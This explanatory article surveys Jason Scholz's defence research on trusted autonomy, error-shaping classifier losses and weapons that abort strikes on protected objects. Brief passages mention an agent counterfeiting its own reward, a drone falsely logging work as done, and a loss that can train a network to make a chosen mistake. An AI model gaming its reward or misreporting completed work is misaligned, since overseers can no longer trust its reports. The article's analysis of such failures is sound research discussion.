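# Jason Scholz's Work on Trusted Autonomy and Ethical Military AI

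## Who is Jason Scholz, and what does "trusted autonomy" mean in this work?

Jason Scholz is an Australian defence scientist who works on trusted autonomy, the study and building of machines that act without continuous human direction and that people have good reason to rely on. He led research at the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), the research arm of Australia's Department of Defence, and later ran Trusted Autonomous Systems (TAS), a not-for-profit company that brings industry, universities and the armed forces together on military robotics. His contributions to the field include a training method that steers a classifier towards less harmful errors and a proposal, made with the ethicist Jai Galliott, for weapons that abort strikes on protected objects. He also co-wrote a DSTG method for dealing with ethics in military AI projects. This work builds on an account of what autonomy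 is, much of which began with his colleague Dale Lambert.

### From DSTG to TAS

In 2005 Scholz worked in the Command and Control Division of the Defence Science and Technology Organisation, DSTG's predecessor. By 2018 he was in DSTG's Joint and Operations Analysis Division. At DSTG he led research on cognitive psychology, decision aids, automated decisions, and the integration of human and machine decision-making, according to his biography on the page for *The Future of Military Technology*, a Law and the Future of War podcast episode. He was chief executive of TAS by December 2020, when he won a prize for contributions to the navy's capabilities, according to the Australian Naval Institute's *Award of the 2020 ANI McNeil Prize* (2020). By April 2021 he was also Innovation Professor (Defence) at RMIT University in Melbourne.

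The slides in *Welcome*, by Alex Zelinsky, then Australia's Chief Defence Scientist, show the thinking that led to TAS. Australia already had driverless trains at Rio Tinto's mines and a fully automated container terminal at Port Botany. Zelinsky classed these as automation, which works where the surroundings stay orderly. Military surroundings are complex and contested, and the consequences of mistakes there are too serious. He gave examples of failure from outside combat. Bad weather stopped a Hyundai contest for self-driving cars in 2014, and Germany cancelled its Euro Hawk drone in 2013 because nobody could verify it for commercial airspace. DSTG responded with a research programme, Tyche, which aimed to put Australia among the world's top five in the science of trusted autonomy within seven years. A Cooperative Research Centre, a partnership between industry and researchers with government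 funding, was to follow.

The government announced that centre, TAS, in July 2017, and the company started in mid-2018, according to Scholz's slides for a 2021 talk, *Current Initiatives & Opportunities*. Its funding came from the federal Next Generation Technologies Fund, the Queensland government and directly from the armed forces. Laird (2021), in *The Eco-System for Next Generation Autonomous Systems and Shaping a Way Ahead*, puts the federal share at $50 million over seven years. By April 2021 Scholz counted 14 projects and more than $250 million in total commitments.

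A company leads each TAS project and owns the resulting intellectual property, while Defence keeps rights in it. University and government scientists work as the company's subcontractors, the reverse of the usual arrangement in defence research. Australian Defence Magazine reported in *First Defence CRC for Trusted Autonomous Systems formed* that BAE Systems, Thales and Lockheed Martin would lead the first projects on land, at sea and in the air. Adelaide's machine-learning institute, AIML (2025), was a university partner on BAE's ground-vehicle project, TAGVIEW. TAS also ran two "common good" activities open to wider use, one on ethics and law and one on the assurance of autonomous systems.

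Glen Schafer was chief executive by about 2024, when a promotional article in Defence Connect credited TAS with 23 projects. Defence IQ's *Glen Schafer* still listed him in that role for a conference in November 2025. The company has since dropped "Defence CRC" from its name. An undated industry listing, AIDN's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited*, describes its current business as "one-to-many robot command" for military and civilian customers. Scholz had been working on that idea since at least 2005.

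### Intent, capability and awareness

Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018) introduce the essay collection *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy* by setting out what autonomy involves. An autonomous agent must act in an environment and persist through what the environment does to it, so a machine destroyed by its own first action has not shown autonomy. They define action as the use of capability to achieve intent, given awareness. Intent is the state of affairs the agent aims for, and awareness is its picture of the world. Capability is anything that changes that picture, usually by changing the world, so the term includes standard procedures as well as missiles. The agent chooses the capability that will reduce the difference between its awareness and its intent.

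A footnote credits this trinity to "Ubiquitous Command and Control", a 2007 article by Lambert and Scholz. The idea is older than that. Lambert and Scholz, in *A Dialectic for Network Centric Warfare*, set it out in June 2005 and attributed it to work that Lambert had published in 1999. The 2005 version comes with a little mathematics. An agent has effects it intends for several future times, and each chain of capability options leads to a predicted state of awareness at those times. The best plan is the chain that solves

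minimise Σₖ difference(iₖ, aₖ)

where iₖ is the effect intended for time k and aₖ is the awareness the plan should produce by then. Lambert and Scholz note that dynamic programming, a standard technique for finding the best sequence of steps, can handle this. They leave the "difference" function open, and most of the difficulty sits there.

Suppose a survey drone has to photograph twelve squares of coastline and return home. Its radio link drops after eight squares, with the battery at 40 per cent. The flight home takes 20 per cent, and each further square takes 8. Returning at once would leave four squares undone. Photographing all four first would need 52 per cent, so the drone would come down on the way home. It should photograph two more squares and then return, which needs 36 per cent and leaves two squares undone.

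But if the designer had scored only the photographs, the best plan would be to finish all twelve squares and ditch in the sea, with the pictures still on board because the link is down. So the designer has to include persistence in the intent from the start. The lost link also shows how the three parts constrain each other. The drone can no longer receive weather warnings (less awareness) or send images (less capability), so it can achieve less.

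One weakness of the definition is that it compares intent with awareness, which can be wrong. If salt covers the drone's lens and the drone still logs each square as done, the measured gap closes even though the coastline has not been photographed. A chapter by Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter in the same collection covers a version of this problem, in which an agent counterfeits its own reward. The trinity by itself does not protect against this problem.

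### Interdependence

Abbass and colleagues accept a common definition of autonomy as self-sufficiency plus self-direction, and add awareness of self. They place autonomy in a social setting, where its mature state is interdependence, so they don't consider a drone that needs no one the ideal. They quote the US Defense Science Board's view that human operators supervise all autonomous systems "at some level". Their scale, from dependence through independence to interdependence, comes from Stephen Covey's self-help book *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective People*. The analogy is useful for sorting cases but provides no evidence about machines.

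A dependent drone needs someone at the joystick and is lost when the link fails. A merely independent drone finishes its survey but ignores a message that another aircraft has already covered two of the squares. Two drones are co-dependent if each navigates by the other's position, so that when one fails, the other does too. An interdependent drone uses help when it is available and works independently when communication stops.

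TAS's own aims, as Laird reproduces them, describe a different fallback. A highly self-sufficient system in trouble seeks human help and, if none comes, goes into a "safe mode of operation". It matters a great deal whether an armed drone that gets no reply carries on or makes itself safe, though it hardly matters for a camera drone. The 2018 introduction does not settle which the armed drone should do.

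### Commanding machines by intent

"Mission command" is a military philosophy, with German roots going back to 1806, in which the superior states what to achieve and the subordinate decides how. Abbass and colleagues apply it to machines. A person expresses an intent, the machine returns a plan, and the person supervises. The human is then "on the loop", able to intervene, rather than "in the loop", approving each action. The survey drone's operator agrees to one plan and then handles exceptions, which leaves time for other drones. The drone could also keep working through the radio silence because it had a goal and didn't need constant steering commands.

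In 2005, Lambert and Scholz had proposed a more radical approach, ubiquitous command and control, as an alternative to network-centric warfare. Under that American doctrine, better networks give forces a shared picture, which lets them coordinate themselves. Lambert and Scholz objected that the doctrine covered awareness and capability in detail but included almost nothing about intent. In their alternative, every ship, aircraft and missile would carry its own command component. The components would be similar enough to work together but not identical, so they could keep different information and opinions. Destroying a headquarters would then weaken command without ending it. Software makes this affordable because expertise encoded in it can be copied cheaply.

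Agreements would replace orders. Any member of the force, human or machine, could state an intent, and others could bid to carry it out through a sequence of request, proposal, offer and acceptance modelled on contract law. Lambert and Scholz cited eBay as proof that a large collective can run this way without a ruling class, and they expected soldiers to call the idea heresy. But a marketplace with customer ratings is very different from a battlefield, where a refund cannot undo the harm from a failed agreement.

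The version Scholz described to Laird in 2021 keeps the contracts but is less unorthodox, because it puts the commander back at the top. Machines tell the operator what they can do, the two sides form an agreement, and machines subcontract to other machines, all "within the commander's intent".

The best evidence that one person can supervise many machines comes from Autonomous Warrior, a 2018 naval exercise. Scholz told Laird that one operator at a workstation controlled 13 semi-autonomous vehicles at once, in the air, on land, on the water and underwater. The number alone is not enough to judge the demonstration. It would help to know how often the operator had to step in and what happened when two vehicles needed attention at the same time.

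### When a machine should refuse

Abbass and colleagues want machines to be able to object, as a subordinate under mission command can. They consider it an important requirement for trust that a machine refuse a goal when it is aware that the goal violates a critical condition, such as the legality of an action. Suppose the survey drone's operator, back in contact, sends it through airspace that an air ambulance has just entered, and only the drone has the ambulance's position. The drone should decline, and an operator who knows that it will decline has more reason to rely on it.

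For weapons, legality mostly means compliance with international humanitarian law, which limits how wars are fought, including whom and what may be attacked. Lambert and Scholz gave the hypothetical example of a missile on its way to destroy a railway bridge as a passenger train crosses. They wanted the missile to wait until the train had gone. Lambert had called such devices "moral weapons" in 1999. The passage is ambiguous about whether the human or the machine makes the final decision. The machine may at times override the human, but people may also override the weapon, with a log kept for review. Lambert and Scholz believed that experiments should determine the balance.

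A machine needs accurate information about its situation to refuse the right orders. A drone with an old airspace map can refuse lawful orders and accept unlawful ones, so machines that can refuse orders still need outside checks. One is the Article 36 review, the legal review of new weapons that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of the states bound by it. Scholz listed these reviews among the legal work of TAS.

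### Trust in both directions

Trust is reliance on something, and trustworthiness is the set of qualities that justify that reliance. In the 2018 collection, Kate Devitt groups those qualities under competence and integrity. People may not use a machine that has both because they don't trust it, or they may trust one that has neither.

Abbass and colleagues also criticize the usual way of studying trust, in which researchers work out what trust means between people and then apply whatever fits to machines, with human acceptance as the goal. They argue that this falls short when both parties are autonomous, because each must establish trust in itself and then in the other, so the machine must also assess the human. They say that only the study of machines can show how it should do this.

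The drone example shows why a machine might need to trust whoever sends its orders. An order that arrives after twenty minutes of silence may come from the operator, from an intruder, or from an operator using an outdated map. A drone that obeys anything on the right frequency is easy to steal, so it needs some basis for relying on the sender, perhaps a valid credential and a check that the order fits the earlier goal. It is doubtful that a credential check counts as trust, and the introduction proposes no way to measure trust of this kind.

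Another chapter in the collection makes trusted autonomy look harder to achieve. Bringsjord and Naveen used an automated theorem prover to prove that an agent that is both autonomous and creative will tend to be untrustworthy from the standpoint of a fully informed rational observer. The proof relies on their formal definitions of those words, so how far it applies to real machines depends on how well the definitions fit them. Bringsjord and Naveen conclude that such machines, like people, need legal and ethical limits on what they can do.

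### The case for assurance

David Tate, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, would prefer less discussion of trust. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy* (2021), he argues that nobody can "build in" trust, because trust belongs to particular people with particular worries. A regulator, an operator and a member of the public need different evidence. For example, when American Airlines brought back the Boeing 737 Max, it publicised that the captain's wife was on the first flight, which may have reassured passengers but was irrelevant to regulators.

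Tate considers a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job well, dependably avoids undesirable behavior, and works with people so that they dependably use it correctly. The last condition covers failures that testing the machine alone would miss. For example, some software for reading medical images helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments, but raised costs in clinics without improving detection. On this view, the authorities need an assurance case, which is a set of explicit arguments that the system is trustworthy enough for a stated use, each supported by evidence from testing. For the survey drone, "we trust it to handle a lost link" becomes a claim such as "after losing its link it stays inside its boundary", along with the required level of confidence and the name of the official who must be convinced.

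Tate was writing about American policy discussions and does not mention Scholz, but the criticism also applies to him. His 2021 slide about the common-good activities begins with the phrase "Building trust". The disagreement is partly about terminology, though, because the slide also lists accreditation, standards, verification and legal review, which are assurance work. Lambert and Scholz had also distinguished preferences, which a system may trade off, from critical requirements, which it must always meet and which call for formal proof where a deployment depends on them.

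Where the two accounts differ, Tate's is more useful to anyone deciding whether to field a machine. The idea of two-way trust helps designers by raising the problem of forged orders, but it can be checked only by asking how often the drone accepts them.

### The 2021 talk

Scholz made his public case for this approach on 8 April 2021, at a seminar of the Williams Foundation, an Australian defence think tank. Australia's armed forces rely on crewed platforms that are "complex, large and few", and he wanted to add machines that are "smart, small and many". He stressed in his slides that these would enhance existing forces, not replace them. The military purpose was to create several ways of finding and striking a target at once, so that an enemy has to counter them all. In a later interview with Laird, he gave the example of balloons that fly at 50,000 to 70,000 feet, cost a few thousand dollars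 each and survive perhaps six uses. In the *Law and the Future of War* episode, Scholz and TAS's chief engineer, Simon Ng, discussed current investments in military technology and the strategic reasoning behind Australia's spending on autonomy.

Cheap, quickly developed machines are harder to assure. Scholz told Laird that such machines would not need 30 years of engineering documents, and that to add a capability "you just download it as software". But evidence about one version of the software may not hold for the next, so every download could reopen the assurance case. His answer was to redesign and test in simulation. TAS tried this in its Cognitive ISR project on surveillance by teams of machines. Engineers built a digital twin, ran the full mission virtually with real hardware connected, and then held an end-to-end demonstration in the real world, which Scholz reported was successful.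 He listed shortening the machine-learning training cycle "to meet real world timelines" among the work still to do.

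## Can a classifier be trained to make the less harmful mistake?

A machine that works in the open needs a classifier, a program that sorts what its sensors pick up into categories such as "pedestrian", "post box" or "rubbish bin". Every classifier makes mistakes, and standard training treats them all as equally bad. In *Learning to Shape Errors with a Confusion Objective* (2018), a chapter he wrote alone for *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, Scholz argues that this makes little sense for a driverless car. Mistaking a pedestrian for a rubbish bin may kill someone, while mistaking a post box for one probably does no harm. He wanted a training method that let users specify which errors they could tolerate and steered the classifier towards those.

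### The target matrix

The method starts from the confusion matrix, a table that counts how often a classifier assigns each true class to each possible class. Rows stand for the true class and columns for the network's answer, so correct answers lie on the diagonal and each kind of mistake has its own cell. The user fills in a second table of the same size, u, in which uᵢⱼ is the weight on having objects of class i end up in class j. Training then minimises the loss

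E = −Σᵢⱼ uᵢⱼ log(Σₘ tᵢₘ yₘⱼ)

where m runs over the examples in a training batch (Scholz used 200 at a time). The label tᵢₘ is 1 if example m really belongs to class i and 0 otherwise, and yₘⱼ is the probability the network gives to class j for that example. The inner sum is therefore the total probability that the network puts on answer j across all the examples of class i. It is a cell of the confusion matrix, with probabilities in place of counts.

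Scholz derives the loss as a maximum-likelihood method, but E is easier to read as a comparison between the user's table and the network's. Ordinary cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, compares each prediction with its label by taking the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, then adds up the results. The total doesn't depend on how the network spreads the remaining probability over the wrong answers, so it can't distinguish a bin from a post box.

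Scholz's loss adds up the probabilities within a class before taking the logarithm, so good results on some examples can hide a bad error on another. Suppose a batch contains two pedestrians. One network gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 of being pedestrians, and another gives each 0.5. Cross-entropy is about 4.6 for the first network and 1.4 for the second, because it heavily penalizes the 0.01. Scholz's loss scores the two networks the same, since both pairs add up to 1. This is an awkward property for a safety method, and the chapter does not discuss it.

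### Why asking for errors costs accuracy

With two classes, pedestrian and bin, let a be the average probability the classifier gives to "pedestrian" over all the real pedestrians. The pedestrian row then contributes −u₁ log a − u₂ log(1 − a) to the loss, apart from a constant.

If the user's row is (1, 0), the loss is −log a, which is lowest when all the probability goes to the true class. If the row is (0.9, 0.1), the loss is lowest at a = 0.9, where it equals 0.325. It rises to 0.470 at a = 0.99 and 0.692 at a = 0.999, so a nearly perfect network scores almost as badly as a useless one that puts 0.5 on everything.

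Scholz bases his general argument on the gradient, the slope that training follows downhill. With cross-entropy, the gradient for a network's weights simplifies to x(y − t), the input times the gap between prediction and label, so it is zero when the prediction is right. His own loss doesn't simplify this way. Its gradient is zero for a perfect classifier only if every off-diagonal entry of u is zero, and he concludes that any other choice of u will compromise overall performance.

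It is harder to say how much this compromises performance, because the loss governs average probabilities rather than decisions. An average of 0.9 could mean that the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for every pedestrian, so it never errs if it picks the most likely class. It could also mean that the network is certain about nine pedestrians and completely misses the tenth. Scholz says no established theory covers how overlapping classes trade off, so he ran experiments.

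The user also cannot forbid an error directly. A zero in a cell means only that the network gains nothing by putting probability there. In the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, all mistakes are equally bad. To steer the network away from one mistake, the user has to put positive numbers in the cells for the others. Scholz used 0.05, which he calls a floor. Even with a floor this small, when there are ten classes and a row has 1 on the diagonal and 0.05 in the other nine cells, the loss is lowest when the network gives the right answer an average probability of only 0.69.

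### Trading errors on handwritten digits

Scholz tested the loss on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. His simple network connected the 784 pixels of each image directly to ten outputs. He also tried it on handwriting from elsewhere: 2,007 digits from the US Postal Service (USPS) and 4,389 that the researcher Alexander Seewald had collected from school students (DIGITS). The first question was whether the new loss does any damage when the user has no preference among errors, so he set u to the identity matrix. These are the resulting accuracies:

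| Loss used in training | MNIST | USPS | DIGITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.926 | 0.771 | 0.687 |
| Square loss | 0.933 | 0.767 | 0.688 |
| Confusion loss, identity matrix | 0.926 | 0.755 | 0.682 |

It does very little damage. The change of handwriting matters far more than the choice of loss.

He then tried to control mistakes involving the digit 4. Each cell below lists, in order, overall accuracy, the number of missed fours (fours that the network classified as another digit), and the number of false fours (other digits that it classified as four).

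| Target matrix | MNIST | USPS | DIGITS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy) | 0.93 / 56 / 88 | 0.77 / 42 / 17 | 0.69 / 79 / 91 |
| Weight 5 on correct fours, no floor | 0.92 / 23 / 193 | 0.74 / 20 / 49 | 0.68 / 33 / 205 |
| Weight 5, floor outside row and column 4 | 0.89 / 34 / 196 | 0.74 / 33 / 33 | 0.63 / 53 / 157 |
| Weight 1, floor outside column 4 | 0.89 / 229 / 10 | 0.74 / 50 / 15 | 0.63 / 101 / 45 |
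| Weight 2, floor outside column 4 | 0.89 / 126 / 32 | 0.74 / 44 / 19 | 0.63 / 72 / 84 |

The steering clearly works on MNIST. Scholz compares the weight of 5 to a hunter's bias towards seeing lions in long grass, which makes the hunter miss fewer lions but have more false alarms.

The number of other mistakes added for each harmful one avoided varies a lot, and can be calculated from his full confusion matrices. With a weight of 5 and no floor, the network missed 33 fewer fours but made 104 more mistakes of other kinds, about three for each one avoided. With a weight of 2 and the floor, it made 56 fewer false fours but 397 more mistakes of other kinds, about seven for each one avoided. A user should accept the second trade-off only if a false four is more than seven times as bad as the mistakes that replace it, as may well be the case for pedestrians and bins.

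The results on unfamiliar handwriting are weaker than Scholz suggests. He writes that the control carried over to both other collections, but on USPS, the weight of 2 with the floor produced more missed fours, more false fours and lower accuracy than plain cross-entropy. The setting that best avoided false fours on USPS removed two of 17.

He also found pairs of digits, such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 5, that he calls pivots. When he reduced the number of nines read as fours, the number of fours read as nines went up. The pivots differed among the three collections, which is a problem for anyone who has to choose a target matrix before seeing the conditions of use.

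Scholz thought he could get good control by avoiding the pivots, and tried to reduce missed sevens and false fours together. Missed sevens fell from 80 to 49 and false fours from 88 to 34, with accuracy at 0.88. In his commentary he mentions a rise in false eights, but false sevens rose much more, from 58 to 376.

### A deeper network

Scholz expected a more capable network to have more room to trade one kind of error for another. He used a 13-layer convolutional network, a type suited to images, which reached 99.2% accuracy when he trained it on MNIST. For the error-shaping test, he trained it on only 1,280 USPS images, again aiming to reduce missed sevens without adding too many false fours. Accuracy fell from 95.7% to 89.3% on USPS, from 89.7% to 78.4% on MNIST and from 69.2% to 53.8% on DIGITS.

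Missed sevens fell from 143 to 78 on MNIST, but only from 268 to 253 on DIGITS. There, the network misclassified 90 fewer sevens as twos, but the number it misclassified as fours rose from 9 to 69. False fours increased in all three collections and more than doubled on MNIST, from 212 to 460. Scholz says the results largely fulfilled the aim, which is a generous assessment. He acknowledges that the tests did not show that the deeper network was better at redistributing errors.

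These figures are also rough. The chapter gives one result per setting and doesn't report how much results varied across repeated runs. The row totals also show that the shaped and unshaped deep networks were tested on somewhat different images.

The loss worked more reliably for the opposite purpose. Scholz showed that it can train a network to make a chosen mistake while most of its other answers stay normal. The people who set the target matrix therefore need as much scrutiny as those who supply the training data.

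### Penalising the bad error directly

In *Every Untrue Label is Untrue in its Own Way*, Resheff, Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017) addressed the same problem by having the user set penalties for bad errors, whereas Scholz's method has the user set a target for all errors. If aᵢⱼ is the penalty for answering j when the truth is i, and pⱼ is the probability the network gives to j, their bilinear loss for one example is Σⱼ aᵢⱼpⱼ. The log-bilinear version is −Σⱼ aᵢⱼ log(1 − pⱼ), which is small when a wrong answer has little probability but rises steeply as the network becomes confident in it. They mix either loss with ordinary cross-entropy, and a setting α between 0 and 1 fixes the share of the penalty term.

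This avoids the floor problem. A user who wants to avoid one particular mistake can penalise the cell for that mistake and leave the others unchanged. The cross-entropy term also scores each example separately, so averaging can't obscure a confident miss on one pedestrian.

The evidence is also better. Resheff and colleagues trained 3,600 networks on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and randomly chose between 10 and 50 of the 90 possible errors to suppress. With the bilinear loss at moderate α, the chosen errors dropped sharply and overall accuracy hardly changed. At α = 0.99, the chosen errors dropped furthest, but overall accuracy fell substantially. On MNIST, the log-bilinear loss suppressed small sets of errors more strongly but reduced accuracy more.

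Resheff and colleagues also tested a more natural preference on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups such as reptiles and insects. A mistake within the right group carried a penalty of 1 and any other mistake a penalty of 5. With the bilinear loss at α = 0.5, the share of mistakes that stayed within the right group rose from 30.9% to 34.6%, and total error fell slightly, from 37.4% to 36.9%. The log-bilinear loss raised the share to 36.6%, but total error rose from 37.3% to 38.5%. The shift is modest, but the bilinear loss achieved it without the large drops in accuracy seen in Scholz's tests. Resheff and colleagues also found something like Scholz's pivots. They attribute some "compulsory errors" to real overlap between classes, which no change of loss can remove.

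### Do the costs belong in training at all?

Both methods build the user's priorities into the network's training. The alternative is to train the network normally and apply the priorities to its output. Suppose a network gives a 5% chance that an object is a pedestrian and a 95% chance that it is a bin, and that missing a pedestrian is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm, answering "bin" has an expected harm of 0.05 × 99 = 4.95, and answering "pedestrian" has an expected harm of 0.95 × 1 = 0.95. The car should therefore treat the object as a pedestrian, and the network does not need retraining.

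*Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on chest X-rays and the CIFAR photographs. In most tests, one class had 99 times the weight of any other. Training without the weights and adjusting afterwards gave a lower average loss in all seven comparisons, even though the loss included the weights. For pneumonia, the loss averaged 0.749 over five runs, against 0.805 for weighted training.

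Their explanation is that a classifier has to learn to tell cases apart as well as choose an answer, and heavy weights weaken the training signal for telling them apart. With a weight of 99, a network that estimates a 10% chance of pneumonia minimizes its expected loss by reporting 92%. If it learns enough to raise its estimate to 50%, the best report is 99%. The large change in the estimate barely changes the output, so training does little to encourage that learning.

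The benefit for actual decisions was smaller. The utility score for pneumonia diagnoses rose from 0.292 to 0.309, but for two other chest conditions it did not improve on average. Autor and colleagues tested class weights, which resemble Scholz's weight of 5 on correct fours, but did not test a full target matrix. They describe a loss that weights both the true class and the answer, similar to Scholz's but applied to each example separately, but they report no experiments with it.

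Small networks may be an exception. In *Contrasting Cost-Agnostic and Cost-Sensitive Losses under Limited Model Capacity via H-Consistency*, Finocchiaro, Shah and Tambe (2025) proved that adjusting the output of a simple model can fail where cost-sensitive training succeeds. A simple model may draw its boundary between two classes at the wrong angle, and a later adjustment can slide the boundary but not turn it. On a two-class credit-risk task, adjustment cut the average cost from 0.796 to 0.685, and cost-sensitive training cut it to about 0.625. The gap narrowed with a larger network. This supports Scholz's case for his simple digit network, and perhaps for a cheap drone with little computing power, but less so for the deep networks he also had in mind.

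Other recent results are mixed. *Deep Neural Networks with Ordinal Loss for Medical Applications* (2026) reports that a loss built on an unequal cost matrix ranked first or second on misclassification cost with every network design tested. In *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, Kang and Mussmann (2026) gave each example its own cost, higher for clear-cut cases than for borderline ones. They found no cost-aware method that consistently beat ordinary cross-entropy on four real datasets.

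The most useful comparison for Scholz's work comes from robotics. Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, trained a simple model to predict when a simulated robot was about to fail. Weighting by severity raised the share of serious events it caught from 0.851 to 0.985, but also raised the false-alarm rate from 0.143 to 0.333. At matched false-alarm rates, the advantage shrank to 0.986 against 0.984. Nearly all of the gain came from making the model more cautious, which changing the threshold can also do.

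Scholz says that the control he achieved over false fours would have been impossible without reshaping the loss, but he reports no attempt to get it by lowering the weight on fours or by adjusting a normal network's output. Adjusting the output would also let one network serve missions with different priorities, whereas a new target matrix means training again. But it depends on reliable probabilities, which may fail in unfamiliar conditions, and Autor and colleagues leave those conditions outside their analysis. Scholz tested only ten tidy classes of digits, a much easier task than a weapon would face in recognising a protected symbol through smoke. He tested no military images, and he lists trials with many more classes among the next steps.

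## Should a weapon be able to abort a strike on a protected object?

A classifier that can recognise a red cross on a hospital roof could stop a missile that people have sent there by mistake. Scholz and Jai Galliott, a former naval officer who led a research group on values in defence technology at the University of New South Wales, argued for building this ability into weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), they call it minimally-just AI, or MinAI. People choose the target, and the weapon can only call off the strike if it detects an unexpected protected symbol, protected site or sign of surrender.

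The article is partly a reply to the movement for a ban. In November 2017, Australian AI researchers asked the prime minister, Malcolm Turnbull, to take a "firm global stand against weaponizing AI". Galliott and Scholz read this as a call to keep AI out of weapons altogether, which would also rule out software that saves lives. They listed attacks with ordinary weapons that such software might prevent, including a missile strike on a Red Cross facility and a guided bomb that hits a bridge as a passenger train crosses.

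### One strike, from order to log

Suppose a commander orders a missile strike on a warehouse full of ammunition. The day before, planners checked the site against their lists of hospitals, schools and religious buildings, and found no match. Overnight, a medical unit set up in the yard, in tents marked with red crosses.

The missile does not choose its own target. As it approaches, its seeker takes images of the area, and its software searches them for anything on a short, fixed list of protected things. When it finds the crosses, the software must then check whether the planners knew about them, because a MinAI weapon responds only to unexpected protected objects. Nobody had recorded a medical unit there, so the missile abandons the order and follows a "failsafe specification". It also generates a log so that investigators can review what happened.

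The article says little about those last two steps. A missile in flight has to come down somewhere, so the failsafe needs a safe place to send it and enough time for it to get there. If the missile destroys itself, the log survives only if the missile has already transmitted it. A useful log would also need the image that triggered the abort and the list of objects the planners expected.

### Why MinAI is a duty and MaxAI is optional

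Maximally-just AI, or MaxAI, is at the other end of the scale and reasons about everything that ethics permits or requires in using force. Galliott and Scholz's example is the "ethical governor" designed by the American roboticist Ronald Arkin. A robot's tactical software proposes lethal actions, and the governor tests each one against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, which are written in formal logic. It has to assess proportionality by weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military gain.

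Both systems can veto an attack. The governor checks a robot's proposals against a whole body of law, while MinAI checks a human order against a short list. MaxAI could also ensure that a morally required attack goes ahead when engineers had not foreseen the need for it, which MinAI cannot do.

Galliott and Scholz argue that MinAI is a moral duty because the technology already exists, would prevent attacks that nobody intends, and leaves the decision to use force with people. MaxAI requires turning values into rules and interpreting many more inputs, which creates more opportunities for a fatal error. They call MaxAI supererogatory, meaning that it may do good but goes beyond what duty requires, and add that it might even prove unethical.

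The best part of this argument is its distinction between stopping force and starting it. A MinAI missile that fails to detect the tents does no extra harm, because an ordinary missile would have hit them anyway. But a mistaken abort could also lead to deaths, for example if the warehouse held rockets about to be fired at a town.

The claim that MinAI needs little interpretation is weaker. Recognising surrender is hard, even though the rule against striking people who surrender is short. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that Arkin's governor can apply its rules only after correctly making fine distinctions about real situations, such as whether a civilian is taking part in the fighting. The same objection applies to MinAI when it looks for surrendering or wounded people. It applies less to painted emblems, and hardly at all to the map coordinates of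 a hospital.

Galliott and Scholz also doubted that the AI needed for MaxAI would arrive soon. They cited crashes involving self-driving cars and Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew after its messages became sexual and racial. They wrote that neural networks could win at Go and poker but could not match human reasoning in open settings such as roads and war zones. The necessary computers might also never fit in a disposable weapon.

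General-purpose language models can now read a rule of engagement in plain English, apply it to a case and give reasons. According to Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the "Guernica of AI"*, militaries have already built such models into their work in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. So the case for preferring MinAI can no longer rest on MaxAI being far off.

The 2018 concerns about human operators have held up better. Galliott and Scholz warned that operators who rely on machines for hard decisions may lose the skill to make those decisions themselves. Küsters and Conradie blame today's failures mainly on human oversight that meets the formal requirement for a person in the loop but is weak in practice, partly because people tend to accept a machine's recommendations.

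### How much could it prevent?

Scholz developed the idea further with Kate Devitt, then chief scientist of TAS, and two other co-authors in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021). The paper cites an analysis of more than 2,000 incidents in which civilians were harmed. Most resulted from human error, with attackers missing signs that civilians were present or mistaking them for fighters.

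Attacks on hospitals provide the strongest argument for MinAI. American forces hit a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan in 2015, and a Saudi-led coalition hit several hospitals in Yemen. The hospitals had reported their locations and displayed a red crescent. The Afghanistan attack and most of those in Yemen were short-notice strikes, in which planners have little time to consult lists of protected sites, but a check inside the weapon would still work.

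An abort function would work only if the weapon could detect the emblem. Devitt and colleagues point out that darkness, dust and cloud can hide an emblem, and that a coloured marking may not stand out to an infrared sensor. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2023) explores emblems that other sensors could detect, including some that send out signals. Devitt and colleagues propose a shared network through which hospitals and aid groups could report their positions to all sides, with a permanent record of who received what. If the reports got through, they would help a weapon whose view of the emblem was poor.

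To show that recognition is feasible, they ran an open-source detector on video of a mobile military hospital. It drew boxes around tents, trucks and red crosses, and a cross inside a tent's box implied that the tent was medical. Two companies working for TAS also tried to detect surrender. Their examples included a person holding a white flag and two people with their hands up, away from a rifle. The paper gives no rates of missed objects or false alarms, so these examples don't show how well the software would work from a fast-moving weapon.

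### A code and a legal standard

*The Case for Ethical AI in the Military* (Galliott and Scholz, 2020), a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, added a code of 14 guidelines for MinAI. Under the code, commanders decide whether to sacrifice specific lives, and commanders, developers and defence departments are accountable for the weapons. Another guideline calls for "mixed initiative agreements", which recall the contracts between people and machines that Lambert and Scholz proposed in 2005. Machines are also to minimise innocent casualties. Taken literally, this goes well beyond a veto, because the machine would have to estimate and compare harms, and MinAI would start to resemble MaxAI.

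Scholz and Galliott also wrote "Ethical Weapons: A Case for AI in Weapons" with Dale Lambert and Robert Bolia, for Roach and Eckert's *Moral Responsibility in Twenty-First-Century Warfare* (2020). In *Taming the Killer Robot* (2022), Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt proposed 11 broader ethical principles for the design of military AI.

The legal proposal dates from 2018. Article 36 reviews cover modified weapons as well as new ones, so adding MinAI to an existing missile would trigger one. Galliott and Scholz note that reviewers usually assess how a weapon performs and assume that people decide when to use it. MinAI would automate part of that decision, so reviewers would also have to test when the weapon aborts.

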